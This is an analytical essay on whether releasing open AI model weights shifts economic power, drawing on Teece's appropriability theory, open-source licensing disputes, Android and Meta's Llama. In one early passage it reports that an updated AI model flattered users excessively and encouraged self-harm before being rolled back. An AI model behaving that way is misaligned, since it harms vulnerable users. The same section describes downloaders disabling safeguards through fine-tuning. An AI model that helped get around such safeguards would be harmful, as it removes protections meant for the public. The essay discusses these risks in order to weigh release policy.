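# Whether releasing open weights matters when data and deployment access hold the real value

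## What an open-weight release gives away, and the argument that it matters little

A company that has trained a large AI model can keep it on machines the company controls and sell access, or publish the weights, the file that makes the model work, and let anyone run a copy. Debate about publishing usually treats it as a trade-off between spreading power over the technology and spreading the means to misuse it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described a tension "between concentrating power and mitigating risks".

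A rival view is that a release gives away less than this suggests, because a model by itself earns little. On this view, profit and influence go to those who own valuable data, can adapt a model to a job, can run it reliably for many people and already have customers. A company that publishes its model therefore shifts very little profit or influence to others. By extension, if published models matter so little, regulators should worry less about their safety risks and more about those from data and deployment.

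### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation in which simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units multiplies the number that crosses it by a weight, which sets how much the first unit's result counts for the second. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction of each next word in enormous quantities of text with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which are the weights plus some other adjustable numbers, according to *Old Moats for New Models*, an analysis of AI competition by the innovation economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), though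 only about 104 billion of them are active at a time.

Once training ends, the weights are just a large file. The newsletter Interconnected put the download for Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro builds, at 1.56 terabytes. Anyone with that file, a description of the network's layout, some code and enough hardware can run the model to produce output, which is called inference.

Most users of commercial AI never handle the weights. Their software sends a request through an API, an interface to a model on someone else's machines, and receives the output. The provider can read the request, refuse it, filter the answer, switch to another version of the model or close the account.

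*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what changes when people can run a model without a provider. Developers of closed models filter inputs and outputs, but someone who downloads a model can leave such filters off. Some API customers can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on new data or tasks, but they do so on the provider's machines, where the provider can monitor them. A downloader can fine-tune on anything, and people have used that freedom to make thousands of variants of open text models with the safeguards disabled.

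The copy is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users. But the developer cannot monitor how people use their copies or make them install a corrected version. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in a model's output and fingerprints that link a modified copy to its source, but notes that both are harder to sustain once the weights are released.

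Ordinary businesses want the same freedoms. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the costs and benefits of open release, lists local storage of sensitive data, customisation and control over when the model changes as reasons. In return, businesses have to deploy and maintain the model and find the machines to run it. The right to download 1.56 terabytes is not much use to a researcher who has only a laptop. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore separates release, the developer's decision to make something available, from access, which depends on whether people have the resources and skills to use it.

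### What the developer keeps

A weights file contains a model's trained parameters but no record of how they were produced. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI that lists what a complete release includes: the parameters, the full code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer that cannot share some of the data must still describe it, including where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with these requirements and found that none included the recipe for its training data.

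The recipe matters to anyone who wants to change a model deeply. In its announcement of *Olmo 3*, the research institute Ai2 argues that many worthwhile changes have to be made early in development, so someone who has only the finished model cannot make them.

The developer also keeps later versions of the model, at least until it decides to release them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the phase that comes after the model has learned to predict text. Moonshot ran reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, across hundreds of domains. For this it needed practice environments, checks on their quality and a system for scheduling the attempts. Someone who downloaded K3 in July had the starting point for K3.1 Pro but none of these. Azoulay and colleagues similarly argue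 that even though the weights of Meta's Llama models are public, Meta's control of its computing resources lets it decide how future versions are trained. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses the term "infrastructural power" for control over what a developer opens, when, and on what conditions.

Timing is one such condition. Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API from 23 October 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. According to Interconnected, Alibaba has tried a stricter arrangement, offering the most advanced version of its Qwen model only on its own cloud.

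An open-weight release also leaves out the service around the model, which includes the apps, servers, customer support and security paperwork. Moonshot offers a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast as the standard one. Mozilla says closed vendors still have a lead partly because they provide security audits and compliance with American health-privacy rules by default.

The licence can also restrict how a model is used. Moonshot AI lets anyone run, copy, modify and sell Kimi K3, and companies may use it internally without further conditions. But a business that sells access to the model must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. When the programmer Willison (2026) looked in late July,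 the marketplace OpenRouter already listed seven providers of K3, most of them charging Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model. Customers can use it as a service, but the weights stay with Anthropic and the hosts it chooses.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model because anyone can download its weights, whether or not its data and code are public. For its first two weeks on sale, the weights could not be downloaded, so it was a closed model. The label describes how people can access a model, regardless of how good it is. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the model's launch that it costs half as much as Opus 5.5 through the two companies' APIs.

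The best current example of an open-source model, as the Open Source Initiative defines the term, is small. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five models along with their training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as K3.1 Pro. Ai2's Olmo 3 models have up to 32 billion.

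Many companies and journalists call any downloadable model "open source". Moonshot's own materials instead say "open weight", a choice Willison noted with approval. Scholars have proposed finer divisions. Solaiman's scale has six levels, from fully closed through staged, hosted and API access to downloadable and fully open. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, reject a single scale because a developer can release the weights but withhold the data, or document everything but restrict deployment. For the question of who gains from a release, the most important distinction is whether outsiders can download the model.

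### The four layers

Azoulay and colleagues describe the industry as a stack of four layers. The bottom layer is computing hardware, mainly the specialised chips that train and run models, along with the networks and software that connect them. The second layer is data and its storage, and the third is the model. The top layer is the application, the product that people use. ChatGPT, for instance, was an application that let people put questions to GPT-4, a model.

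The developer trains a model, and the deployer turns it into a product. One company often does both. Moonshot, for example, trains K3.1 Pro and also sells Kimi Code, a programming tool. An open-weight release separates the two roles, since any company with the hardware can deploy a model it did not develop.

The release gives away one version of the third layer, the model weights. Whoever had the chips, the data and the customers before the release still has them.

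### The argument in five steps

The case for treating open releases as unimportant then runs as follows.

1. Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's exclusive control of that model and lowers what anyone can charge for it.
2. Turning weights into a good service or a lasting business takes data, adaptation, serving capacity and distribution.
3. Few firms hold these.
4. So an open release leaves economic power where it was.
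5. So safety policy should care little about weights and much about data and deployment.

Premise 1 rests on ordinary competition. If ten companies can run the same file, a customer who dislikes one company's price can go to another, so the price drifts towards the cost of running the machines. This also puts pressure on the prices of closed models, more strongly the smaller the capability gap, which is how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which states the economic part of the argument more bluntly than most, observes that "model weights can be copied in minutes".

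The same paper asserts a version of premise 2, that "value does not reside in models" but in proprietary data and in the ability to run systems dependably where failure has serious consequences. Its examples of data are a health system's thirty years of patient records and a law firm's accumulated case outcomes, which no one can collect from the public internet. Azoulay and colleagues reach a similar position using the economist David Teece's older theory of complementary assets, the other things a firm needs before an innovation earns money. They list six for AI: computing facilities, the capacity to serve a model to users, safety and governance procedures, influence over benchmarks, non-public training data, and the data that a product's own users generate. Supporters of premise 2 can also point to a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData. In the survey, 79% of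 developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributes that gap to tooling, not to the models' abilities.

The obvious evidence for premise 3 is cost. Azoulay and colleagues cite Meta's plan to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth roughly $10 billion at retail prices. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) adds that computing resources, access to data and technical expertise create hierarchies among users of open models as well.

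In step 4, power staying "where it was" means staying with the firms that hold the scarce assets, which may or may not include the developer. The step is therefore consistent with premise 1, under which the developer gives up exclusive control by publishing. A giant with its own data centres and a billion users can publish a model and lose little, while a start-up with nothing but the model can lose a great deal, and the gain may go to the cloud companies that host it. Interconnected describes Chinese developers in something like this position, with other firms collecting part of the revenue that their models generate. Customers can still benefit, since they may pay much less even if they depend on the same few suppliers. Azoulay and colleagues expect such a market, with newcomers confined largely to building applications on foundations that the leading firms control.

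Up to this point the argument concerns money and bargaining power. Step 5 concerns harm, and it does not follow from step 4 without a further premise, which people who make the argument seldom state:

*Hidden premise: what is scarce for making a profit is also scarce for doing harm.*

Even if steps 1 to 4 are true, step 5 also assumes that someone who wants to use a downloaded model for an attack faces obstacles like those of a company trying to earn money from it, or others equally hard to overcome. The company has to win customers, keep the service running, satisfy auditors and stay ahead of competitors doing the same thing. The assumption may be right, but figures on prices, market shares and profits cannot settle it, because they measure what a business needs. Evidence for step 5 would have to show what a given harm requires and how much the release adds to what people could already get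 without it (the marginal risk). The answer could also differ from one harm to another. A fraud that depends on millions of automated conversations needs serving capacity much as a business does, while a plan that depends on one correct answer needs very little.

The hidden premise matters a lot because steps 1 to 4 weaken one of the main reasons for publishing weights, the hope of spreading power more widely. Someone who accepts those steps can conclude that open releases are mostly harmless and mostly unimportant, but only if they also accept the premise. Otherwise they face a much more troubling conclusion, that releases redistribute little power and still put dangerous abilities in more hands.

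## Appropriability and complementary assets

The economic steps of the argument rest on a theory that Teece published in 1986. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 paper, Teece tries to explain why companies that invent important products often make little money from them while imitators or suppliers do well. His answer depends mainly on how easily others can copy the invention and who owns the complementary assets. By 1999, the original was the most cited paper its journal had ever published, according to Teece's own list of publications.

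### How the theory works

Appropriability is how far an innovator can stop others from copying an innovation and so keep the returns. It depends on the law and the technology. Teece argues that patents often protect less than they seem to, because rivals can "invent around" many of them at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a company can release its product without revealing the technology behind it. Know-how that lives in people's skills is harder to copy than know-how that is written down. An appropriability regime is "tight" where protection is strong, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. It is "loose", or "weak" in most later writing, where protection is almost impossible, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan within fixed limits that anyone can use after reading a description.

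Secrecy protects a closed AI model much as it protects the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, since customers never see the weights. Teece treated the appropriability regime as a fact about law and technology that a company has to accept, but a developer that publishes its weights chooses a weak regime for that model.

Complementary assets come in three kinds, depending on who needs whom:

- A *generic* asset serves many purposes. Ordinary factory equipment can make most of a running shoe.
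- With a *specialised* asset, the dependence runs one way. Container shipping depends on trucks more than trucking depends on containers, because a truck can switch to a flatbed at low cost.
- With *cospecialised* assets, it runs both ways. Mazda's rotary engine needed special repair shops, and the shops needed the engine.

A company can rent generic assets from many suppliers, so no supplier can demand much. Specialised assets require an investment that becomes worthless if the deal falls through. Fewer companies make that investment, and those that do can demand better terms. Combining these two types of asset with the two regimes gives four predictions about who profits.

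| | Generic assets | Specialised or cospecialised assets |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight regime** | The innovator, which can simply license the invention | Usually the innovator, which has time to build or buy the assets |
| **Weak regime** | Customers, and whichever producers have the lowest costs | Whoever owns the assets: innovator, imitator or a third company |

In the bottom right-hand case, the asset owner could conceivably take all the profit, but Teece expects this only if the owner has an airtight monopoly over the asset, which is rare.

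Complementary assets count for little while an industry is still trying out very different designs and production is small. They become decisive once one design wins and companies start competing on price. Azoulay and colleagues lean towards the view that AI has reached that point and that the winning design is the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models.

### The CT scanner and the IBM PC

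EMI, a British electronics and record company, invented the CT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and began selling it in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed training and servicing. EMI could not provide either and was slow to see how much they mattered. Rivals could examine the machine and copy its main features, and two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already had experienced sales staff and a reputation for reliable service. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a rescue by another company.

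The case fits the theory well, but EMI also had other problems. In 1977 the US government began to require approval for hospitals' most expensive purchases, which shrank the market. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, an essay from May 2026, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue instead that EMI failed because it spent all its revenue from the scanner on staying technically ahead. They see AI developers in the same position, spending the income from each model on training the next. If they are right, a better service network might not have saved EMI.

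The IBM PC is the opposite case, and closer to an open release. It had an ordinary design when IBM launched it in 1981, and most of its parts came from outside suppliers. IBM also published technical information about the operating system so that other companies could write software for the machine. IBM estimated that at least 3,000 hardware and software products were available for it by mid-1983. IBM could be this open because it had a trusted name, a service organisation and access to shops. Teece thinks the name was perhaps IBM's greatest cospecialised asset.

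The same openness let other manufacturers build compatible machines, which soon cut into IBM's lead. Teece still judged the return on IBM's investment attractive. Narayanan and Kapur point out in *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay on how AI companies might make lasting profits, that PC hardware later became a commodity and IBM sold the business to Lenovo. So an innovator with the right assets can do very well from an open design for a while, even if it later loses the market.

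### A worked example

Suppose an AI service is worth 100 to a user and costs 20 to run. The question is who keeps the remaining 80.

If many equally good hosting companies compete to run a closed model, they can't earn more than their costs, so the developer can charge them a fee of up to 80. The user pays 100.

If the developer publishes the weights, the fee disappears. The hosts undercut one another until the price reaches 20, and users keep the whole 80.

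Now suppose one host owns the distribution, perhaps because it makes the office software people already work in. Any rival would have to spend 50 more to reach each user, so it would lose money at any price below 70. The host can therefore charge up to 70. At that price, it keeps 50 per user and leaves each user 30.

More generally, if *v* is the value to the user, *c* the running cost and *h* the rivals' extra cost, the favoured host keeps the smaller of *h* and *v* − *c*, and users get the rest. If rivals had to spend 80 or more to reach each user, the host would keep everything and users would gain nothing from the release.

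The last case should be compared with a closed model in the same market, where the same host already owns the distribution. Without that comparison, the case seems to support step 4 of the argument, since a company with an existing advantage ends up with most of the money. With a closed model, the developer could earn 30 by selling through the rival hosts, whose costs are 70, and would bargain with the favoured host over the other 50.

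| | Price | Developer keeps | Favoured host keeps | Users keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, equal hosts | 100 | 80 | – | 0 |
| Open weights, equal hosts | 20 | 0 | – | 80 |
| Closed model, one favoured host | 100 | 30 to 80 | 0 to 50 | 0 |
| Open weights, one favoured host | 70 | 0 | 50 | 30 |

If there is a favoured host, the developer loses everything it was earning when it publishes the weights. Users gain 30, and the host keeps all of the 50 it previously had to share. The owner of the scarce asset therefore stays strong, as stated in step 4, and may even grow stronger, but publication also changes the outcome for the developer and users.

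The example also assumes that the user has no other model to choose from. Suppose instead that a slightly worse open model is worth 90 and equal hosts sell it for 20, which gives the user a gain of 70. The developer of the closed model must offer the user at least the same gain, so it can charge no more than 30 and keeps 10, the difference in value between the two models. An open release can therefore reduce the profits of companies that released no weights.

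### The theory applied to generative AI

In *Old Moats for New Models*, which Azoulay and colleagues published in 2025, each of the six complementary assets could help the leading developers in its own way:

- **Computing facilities.** The equipment needed to train a leading model gets more expensive as models grow.
- **Serving capacity.** Running a popular model can cost more than training it did. A company that owns a browser or a messaging app can also make its own model the default there.
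- **Safety and governance procedures.** A company with a record of testing and audits has more credibility with regulators. Strict safety rules could therefore strengthen the leaders, much as Europe's privacy law increased concentration among suppliers of web services.
- **Benchmarks.** Leading companies help to build the tests that the field uses to compare models.
- **Non-public training data.** If courts decide that training on copyrighted works requires permission, perhaps only rich companies will be able to buy enough of it.
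- **Data from users.** People's corrections and ratings can improve a model, which attracts more people. Azoulay and colleagues think it is too early to say that this loop will favour large companies.

Some of these assets are harder to get than others. Benchmarks look like the weakest of the six, since academic researchers build them too. Computing is the most disputed. *Going Headless?* (2026), a paper about companies that sell AI to particular industries, treats it as generic because anyone can rent it. That is fair for a company running a finished model, but much less so for one training a leading model, which needs huge numbers of the newest chips at once. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite projections that AI chips would take 60% of the output of one advanced manufacturing process at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies hold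 multi-year contracts with TSMC that a newcomer could not quickly match.

Azoulay and colleagues base their forecast of an oligopoly, a market that a few companies dominate, on the six assets. They allow that today's leaders may not be the companies that dominate, because the decisive assets may not exist yet. In that case, companies not yet founded could end up in control, but there would still be only a few of them.

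They also reject the idea that technical openness by itself brings competition, and call the historical link between the two weak. Drug companies guard their discoveries with patents and secrecy, yet several often sell successful products of the same type. The patents on synthetic insulin's formulation expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution. These examples show that openness is neither necessary for competition nor enough to ensure much of it. They do not show how much worse the insulin market would be if the patents were still in force, which is closer to what someone deciding about open weights needs to know.

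### How hard it is to copy a model

Azoulay and colleagues give conflicting assessments of appropriability. In the introduction, they argue that patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep new companies out for long. In a later section, they find that the pioneers have "a tight appropriability regime", because the pioneers can withhold their weights and training data and because much of the skill of training a model can't be learned from a textbook. Then, after discussing the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama weights, they conclude that attempts to control access by keeping details secret have failed.

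They call the middle verdict interim and expect knowledge to spread as engineers change jobs. Much of the tension also goes away if one separates copying a particular model from building another that is just as good, since secrecy can protect against the first much better than the second. Copying GPT-4 exactly is close to impossible without its weights, while building a rival takes money and know-how, and the know-how spreads.

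Catalini, an economist at MIT, treats the second sense as the important one. In an August 2026 essay, he argues that AI models are "difficult to protect and easy to learn from", so the appropriability regime is weak and the value goes to whatever limits large-scale deployment. Rivals can learn a good deal even from a closed model, for instance by training another model on its outputs (distillation).

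One of Catalini's historical parallels suggests that a large customer's business can also be a scarce asset, even to a company that owns the railroad tracks. In the 1870s the Pennsylvania Railroad was the world's largest freight carrier, and most of the oil it carried belonged to Standard Oil, its largest customer. When a company affiliated with the railroad began refining oil, Standard Oil moved its freight to other lines. The price war that followed, together with a great strike, exhausted the railroad's funds. Within months it was paying Standard Oil 20 cents a barrel, even on crude it carried for Standard Oil's competitors. Catalini thinks companies that have valuable work for AI to do, and their own data to go with it, are in a position similar to Standard Oil's when they deal with AI developers today.

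*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) also finds weak appropriability in AI, but mostly in applications built on general-purpose models. These models can roughly imitate products that classify, summarise or draft documents. That hurts a start-up whose product does little else, but it does not show that the general-purpose model is itself easy to copy. The paper also adds a type of complementary asset to the theory, "accountability assets", which are meant to help a company defend its AI-supported work afterwards.

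An open release changes more when the appropriability regime is tight, because the developer gives up an advantage it could have kept for a long time. In a weak regime, rivals would soon have matched the model anyway, so publishing the weights mainly lets them do so sooner. The argument that open releases matter little is therefore stronger if the regime is weak. Catalini thinks it is weak, but he still expects open weights to affect what companies build, which companies build it and who collects the returns.

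### When an asset loses its value

The main limit of the theory, which Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, is that technical change can make a scarce asset worthless. They cite DeepMind research showing that developers could largely use more training data in place of a larger model, and cheaper fine-tuning methods that have reduced the need to retrain whole models. The assets also matter less in some fields than in others. After DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, an academic laboratory quickly followed with its own model, RoseTTAFold. The training data were mostly public, and the users were scientists who did not need a polished service.

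The economist Joshua Gans makes a stronger objection. He agrees with Azoulay and colleagues that companies will struggle to keep others from building foundation models, and that complementary assets determine who wins, but he doubts that anyone can tell in advance which assets those will be. In the 1990s, many people, including Gans, thought it was clear that the telephone companies would win the internet economy because they owned the lines into people's homes. Governments worked hard to open up those lines, but by the time they succeeded, no one thought of the telephone companies as the winners any more. Google, which did not exist when the worrying began, had won by solving the internet's biggest problem, which was that people could not find what they wanted. Gans admits that he does not know what AI's equivalent problem is.

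The theory is hard to use for forecasting. After the event, one can nearly always find some scarce asset that the winner owned, so the theory can explain almost any result. Its predictions can be proved wrong only if someone names the assets beforehand, as Azoulay and colleagues did.

### Which forecasts can be checked by now

They wrote in 2024, when GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were recent models, and their forecast of a small group at the top has held up. Narayanan and Kapur count at least three companies that have stayed at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the assets do not fully explain who is in the group. Meta has enormous computing facilities and apps that reach billions of people, yet Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that both Meta and xAI find it hard to keep up "even with almost unlimited resources". OpenAI and Anthropic started without such assets and often rent infrastructure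 from competitors, which has worked better than the theory would suggest.

The forecast that newcomers would largely have to settle for building applications has done worse. Moonshot and DeepSeek are newcomers, and both train foundation models. According to the investor Tunguz, in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 was due. The forecast could still hold if it is limited to the very best models. OpenAI and Anthropic now also sell their own applications, such as ChatGPT and the programming tool Claude Code, so start-ups compete with model developers in the layer where Azoulay and colleagues expected start-ups to have the most room.

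Azoulay and colleagues also doubted that Meta, their candidate for a "rogue" giant that might keep the market open, would continue to publish its models. Meta has since stopped publishing its newest models, according to daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*.

It is harder to say whether the small number of leading companies has limited competition. In theory, two sellers are enough to push the price down to the running cost if their products are nearly identical and customers can switch easily, which economists call Bertrand competition. Narayanan and Kapur think that access to frontier models meets these conditions unusually well. Cheaper open models add to the pressure on prices. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, the blog post that the daily.dev page summarises, Alderson reports that dozens of companies host open models, generally for less than a tenth of the frontier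 price per token.

That price difference also shows that many customers do not regard open models as equivalent, or they would have switched already. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, programming agents are the first large market in which people will keep paying much more for the best closed model. Narayanan and Kapur are describing where prices will end up once the industry matures, and they expect developers to avoid that outcome by making it hard for customers to leave. If this works, the stored memory, custom workflows and habits that build up around one supplier's product may decide who profits. Azoulay and colleagues did not list these as a separate asset.

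## Open core and the reasons firms give one layer away

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of what it could have charged for the model. Software companies have given away software for decades, usually because they expected to earn more from something else. If AI developers publish weights for the same reason, their releases suggest where they expect to make money, and they may stop publishing when that expectation changes.

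### Ways to earn money around a free product

An open-core company gives away a central product and sells proprietary additions to it. GitLab, which makes software for storing and reviewing code, publishes a free edition and charges for features that large companies want, such as extra security checks.

Companies can also make money from free software by selling support or hosting. Thousands of people write Linux, a free operating system, and companies pay Red Hat for tested versions, fixes and help. A hosting company runs free software on its own machines and charges for the service. In both cases, customers mainly pay for work they could in principle do themselves, whereas an open-core company has to keep some of its code secret or restrict its use.

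A company can also give something away to raise demand for another product that people use with it. Joel Spolsky's 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V* describes this as turning a product's complements into cheap commodities. Suppose three jobs are worth $12, $8 and $5 to businesses, and each needs $4 of computing and a model that costs $6. Only the first job is worth doing, so the seller of computing earns $4. If an equally good model becomes free, all three jobs are worth doing and the seller earns $12. That $8 gain is more than the $6 the model's owner loses.

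The seller of computing gains that $8 no matter who publishes the model, so it would rather someone else paid for the training. It will pay for training only if the extra sales cover the cost, which is easiest for a company that already sells a lot of computing.

What a developer releases should depend on how it makes money. An open-core developer has to hold something back, perhaps its best model. A company that sells chips or advertising can give away its best model, at least until it sees the model as a product.

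Research on software suggests that companies seldom choose between opening everything and opening nothing. In *How Open Is Open Enough?* (2003), the management scholar Joel West described two compromises. A company can open whole layers of its technology, usually those where it has little chance to stand out, and keep the rest closed. Or it can partly open a layer, on terms that help customers but make the technology hard for competitors to use.

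Joachim Henkel studied the same behaviour, known as selective revealing, among companies that adapt Linux for machines and devices. In a survey of 268 developers, published in 2006, he found that companies revealed about half of the code they wrote. Linux's licence requires companies to share their changes with anyone who receives the software, but they could delay doing so or put valuable code in separate modules. In *Cui Bono?* (2013), Alexy, George and Salter argue that a company may also reveal knowledge to influence what other people work on, because outsiders who build on its technology make things that fit its own products.

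### When cloud companies sell other people's code

An ordinary open-source licence lets anyone sell the software as a service, so Amazon could host a popular database and charge for it without paying the company that had written most of it. Between 2018 and 2024, four software companies changed their licences to stop competitors from doing this. In three cases the competitors responded with a fork, an independent continuation of the last openly licensed version.

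| Software | Licence change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018 | Amazon built DocumentDB, a service that accepts many of MongoDB's commands |
| Elasticsearch, a search engine from Elastic | January 2021 | Amazon started a fork, OpenSearch |
| Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up cloud systems | August 2023 | Smaller competitors and their allies started a fork, OpenTofu |
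| Redis, a database that keeps data in memory | March 2024 | Amazon, Google, Oracle and others backed a fork, Valkey |

MongoDB's new licence requires a company that sells the database as a service to publish the code of nearly everything it uses to run that service. Elastic and Redis offered the same licence as one of two options. HashiCorp instead barred competing commercial offerings, though each version becomes open source after four years. HashiCorp was mainly targeting small companies that sold services around Terraform, so the disputes were not always between a small author and a giant cloud company.

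The effect of a licence change on revenue is hard to see. Rachel Stephens of the analyst firm RedMonk looked at the finances of several companies that had changed their licences, including MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, and in 2024 reported no clear link between the change and better results. MongoDB's revenue rose from about $267 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion six years later, but by then most of it came from Atlas, the hosting service that MongoDB had launched two years before it changed the licence. Stephens's comparison covers few companies, and we can't know how each would have done under its old licence, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

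The effect on contributors is clearer. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), by researchers at CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities, compares the three forks with the originals. People from a wider range of organisations worked on the forks, especially when a neutral foundation ran them. Redis had relied heavily on outside programmers and lost its regular ones after the change. Elastic lost much less because its own employees had been doing most of the work.

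Some users gained from the disputes. Amazon priced its Valkey service 20% to 33% below its equivalent Redis service. Elastic restored an open-source licence option in 2024, and Redis did the same in 2025. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, argued that the restriction had worked, since Amazon was by then committed to its own fork. A less flattering explanation is that both companies wanted to win back programmers who had left.

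The cloud companies had the customers and owned the machines, and they kept a strong position regardless of the licence. That fits the argument that opening one layer leaves power with whoever owns the others. But the original open licences also gave users an alternative when the terms changed, which closed software would not have done.

### Android

Google publishes the basic code of Android, its phone operating system, and anyone can build a phone with it. Google keeps control of the Play Store, Maps and the background software that many apps need. It can afford to give the operating system away because it earns most of its money from advertising, and every phone with Google search adds to that revenue.

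In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over the conditions it attached to the closed parts of Android. A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google's search app and Chrome browser, and promise not to sell any phone or tablet that ran an unapproved fork of Android. The Commission found that this promise had kept several large manufacturers from selling devices running Amazon's fork, Fire OS. Google also paid some manufacturers and phone networks not to install a rival search service.

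The EU's General Court rejected the Commission's finding about those payments in September 2022 but upheld most of the decision, and set the fine at €4.125 billion. Google appealed to the Court of Justice. In June 2025, Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advises that court, recommended that it dismiss the appeal.

The case matters here because Google's power came partly from contracts, which a regulator can change, and partly from owning things that were hard to build.

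Huawei's experience gives some idea of what the closed parts are worth. In May 2019, US sanctions stopped Google from supplying them for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use Android's open code, but its phone sales outside China fell steeply. Missing apps explain only part of the fall, because further sanctions cut off much of Huawei's chip supply the next year.

In China, however, where Google's services have long been unavailable, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo built huge businesses on Android with their own app stores. The open code had a large effect on who made money there, because other companies could supply what Google kept back.

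### The comparison with the 1990s

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the economist Marco Taboga (2026) compares open-weight models with the open-source software that spread in the 1990s. Software vendors at first feared that a good free substitute would wipe out their profits. Three decades later, companies still make money from both open-source and proprietary software.

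Taboga's explanation begins with the customers. Open source suited organisations with strong engineering teams, which wanted to inspect and change the code or avoid paying for every user. Many others wanted a finished system and someone to call when it failed. Closed vendors also added services that were harder to replace, and cheap software helped the whole market grow. For example, free web servers helped make the commercial internet possible, which increased demand for paid databases and later for cloud computing. Closed vendors eventually adopted open source themselves. Microsoft was once openly hostile to Linux but now supports it on its cloud.

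Taboga acknowledges that not every company survived, even though the industry did. Sun Microsystems, which sold expensive servers with its own operating system, lost much of that business to cheap machines running Linux, and Oracle bought the company in 2010. Because profits moved to different companies, even this fairly reassuring precedent counts against the claim that giving away one layer leaves economic power where it was.

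Taboga also warns that open weights are "not a volunteer commons". A programmer can fix a fault in Linux in an evening, and the maintainers can add the fix to the version everyone uses. But training a large model is a single big expense that one company usually has to bear. Taboga cites a Stanford AI Index estimate that the computing for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 cost about $170 million.

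Outsiders who build on published weights mostly produce separate models. By the end of 2023, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups descended from Llama, according to Azoulay and colleagues. This work didn't change Llama itself, but Meta could learn from it. Outsiders also improved the tools around the model, for instance with ways to store the weights less precisely so that they fit on smaller machines. The difference between open weights and open-source software is therefore smaller than it first seems, particularly for a product like Elasticsearch that one company mostly writes.

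The more important difference may be that released models become outdated faster than released software. A small team of engineers can keep a forked database useful for many years, but a forked model soon falls behind unless someone pays for more training. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and was selling its successor by October.

AI developers can stop being open more easily than MongoDB could. MongoDB had to change the licence on a product people already relied on, and it faced a public dispute when it did. An AI developer can leave its old licence alone and withhold the next model's weights. Users still have the old weights, but those protect them less each month. They are better protected if another developer keeps publishing weights.

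### Meta and the "rogue" giant

Meta's first large language models were only partly open. In 2022, Meta published OPT with detailed training notes but did not release the weights of the largest version to the public. In 2023, it offered the first Llama model to people who applied for access, and someone posted the weights online about a week after applications opened. Meta then adopted openness as a strategy.

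In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the company releases its model weights. Meta does not make its living by selling access to models, so it loses less revenue by publishing one than OpenAI would. Zuckerberg also complained about years of building apps under Apple's rules and wanted to avoid a similar dependence on another company's AI. A widely used free model would make that dependence less likely, and Meta could also use any tools that other companies built for it.

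Meta still protected itself from its largest competitors. The Llama licence let companies use the model for free only if they had fewer than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. This excluded almost only a few very large companies, and is an example of what West called opening a layer partly. Early versions of the licence also barred people from using Llama's output to train other language models.

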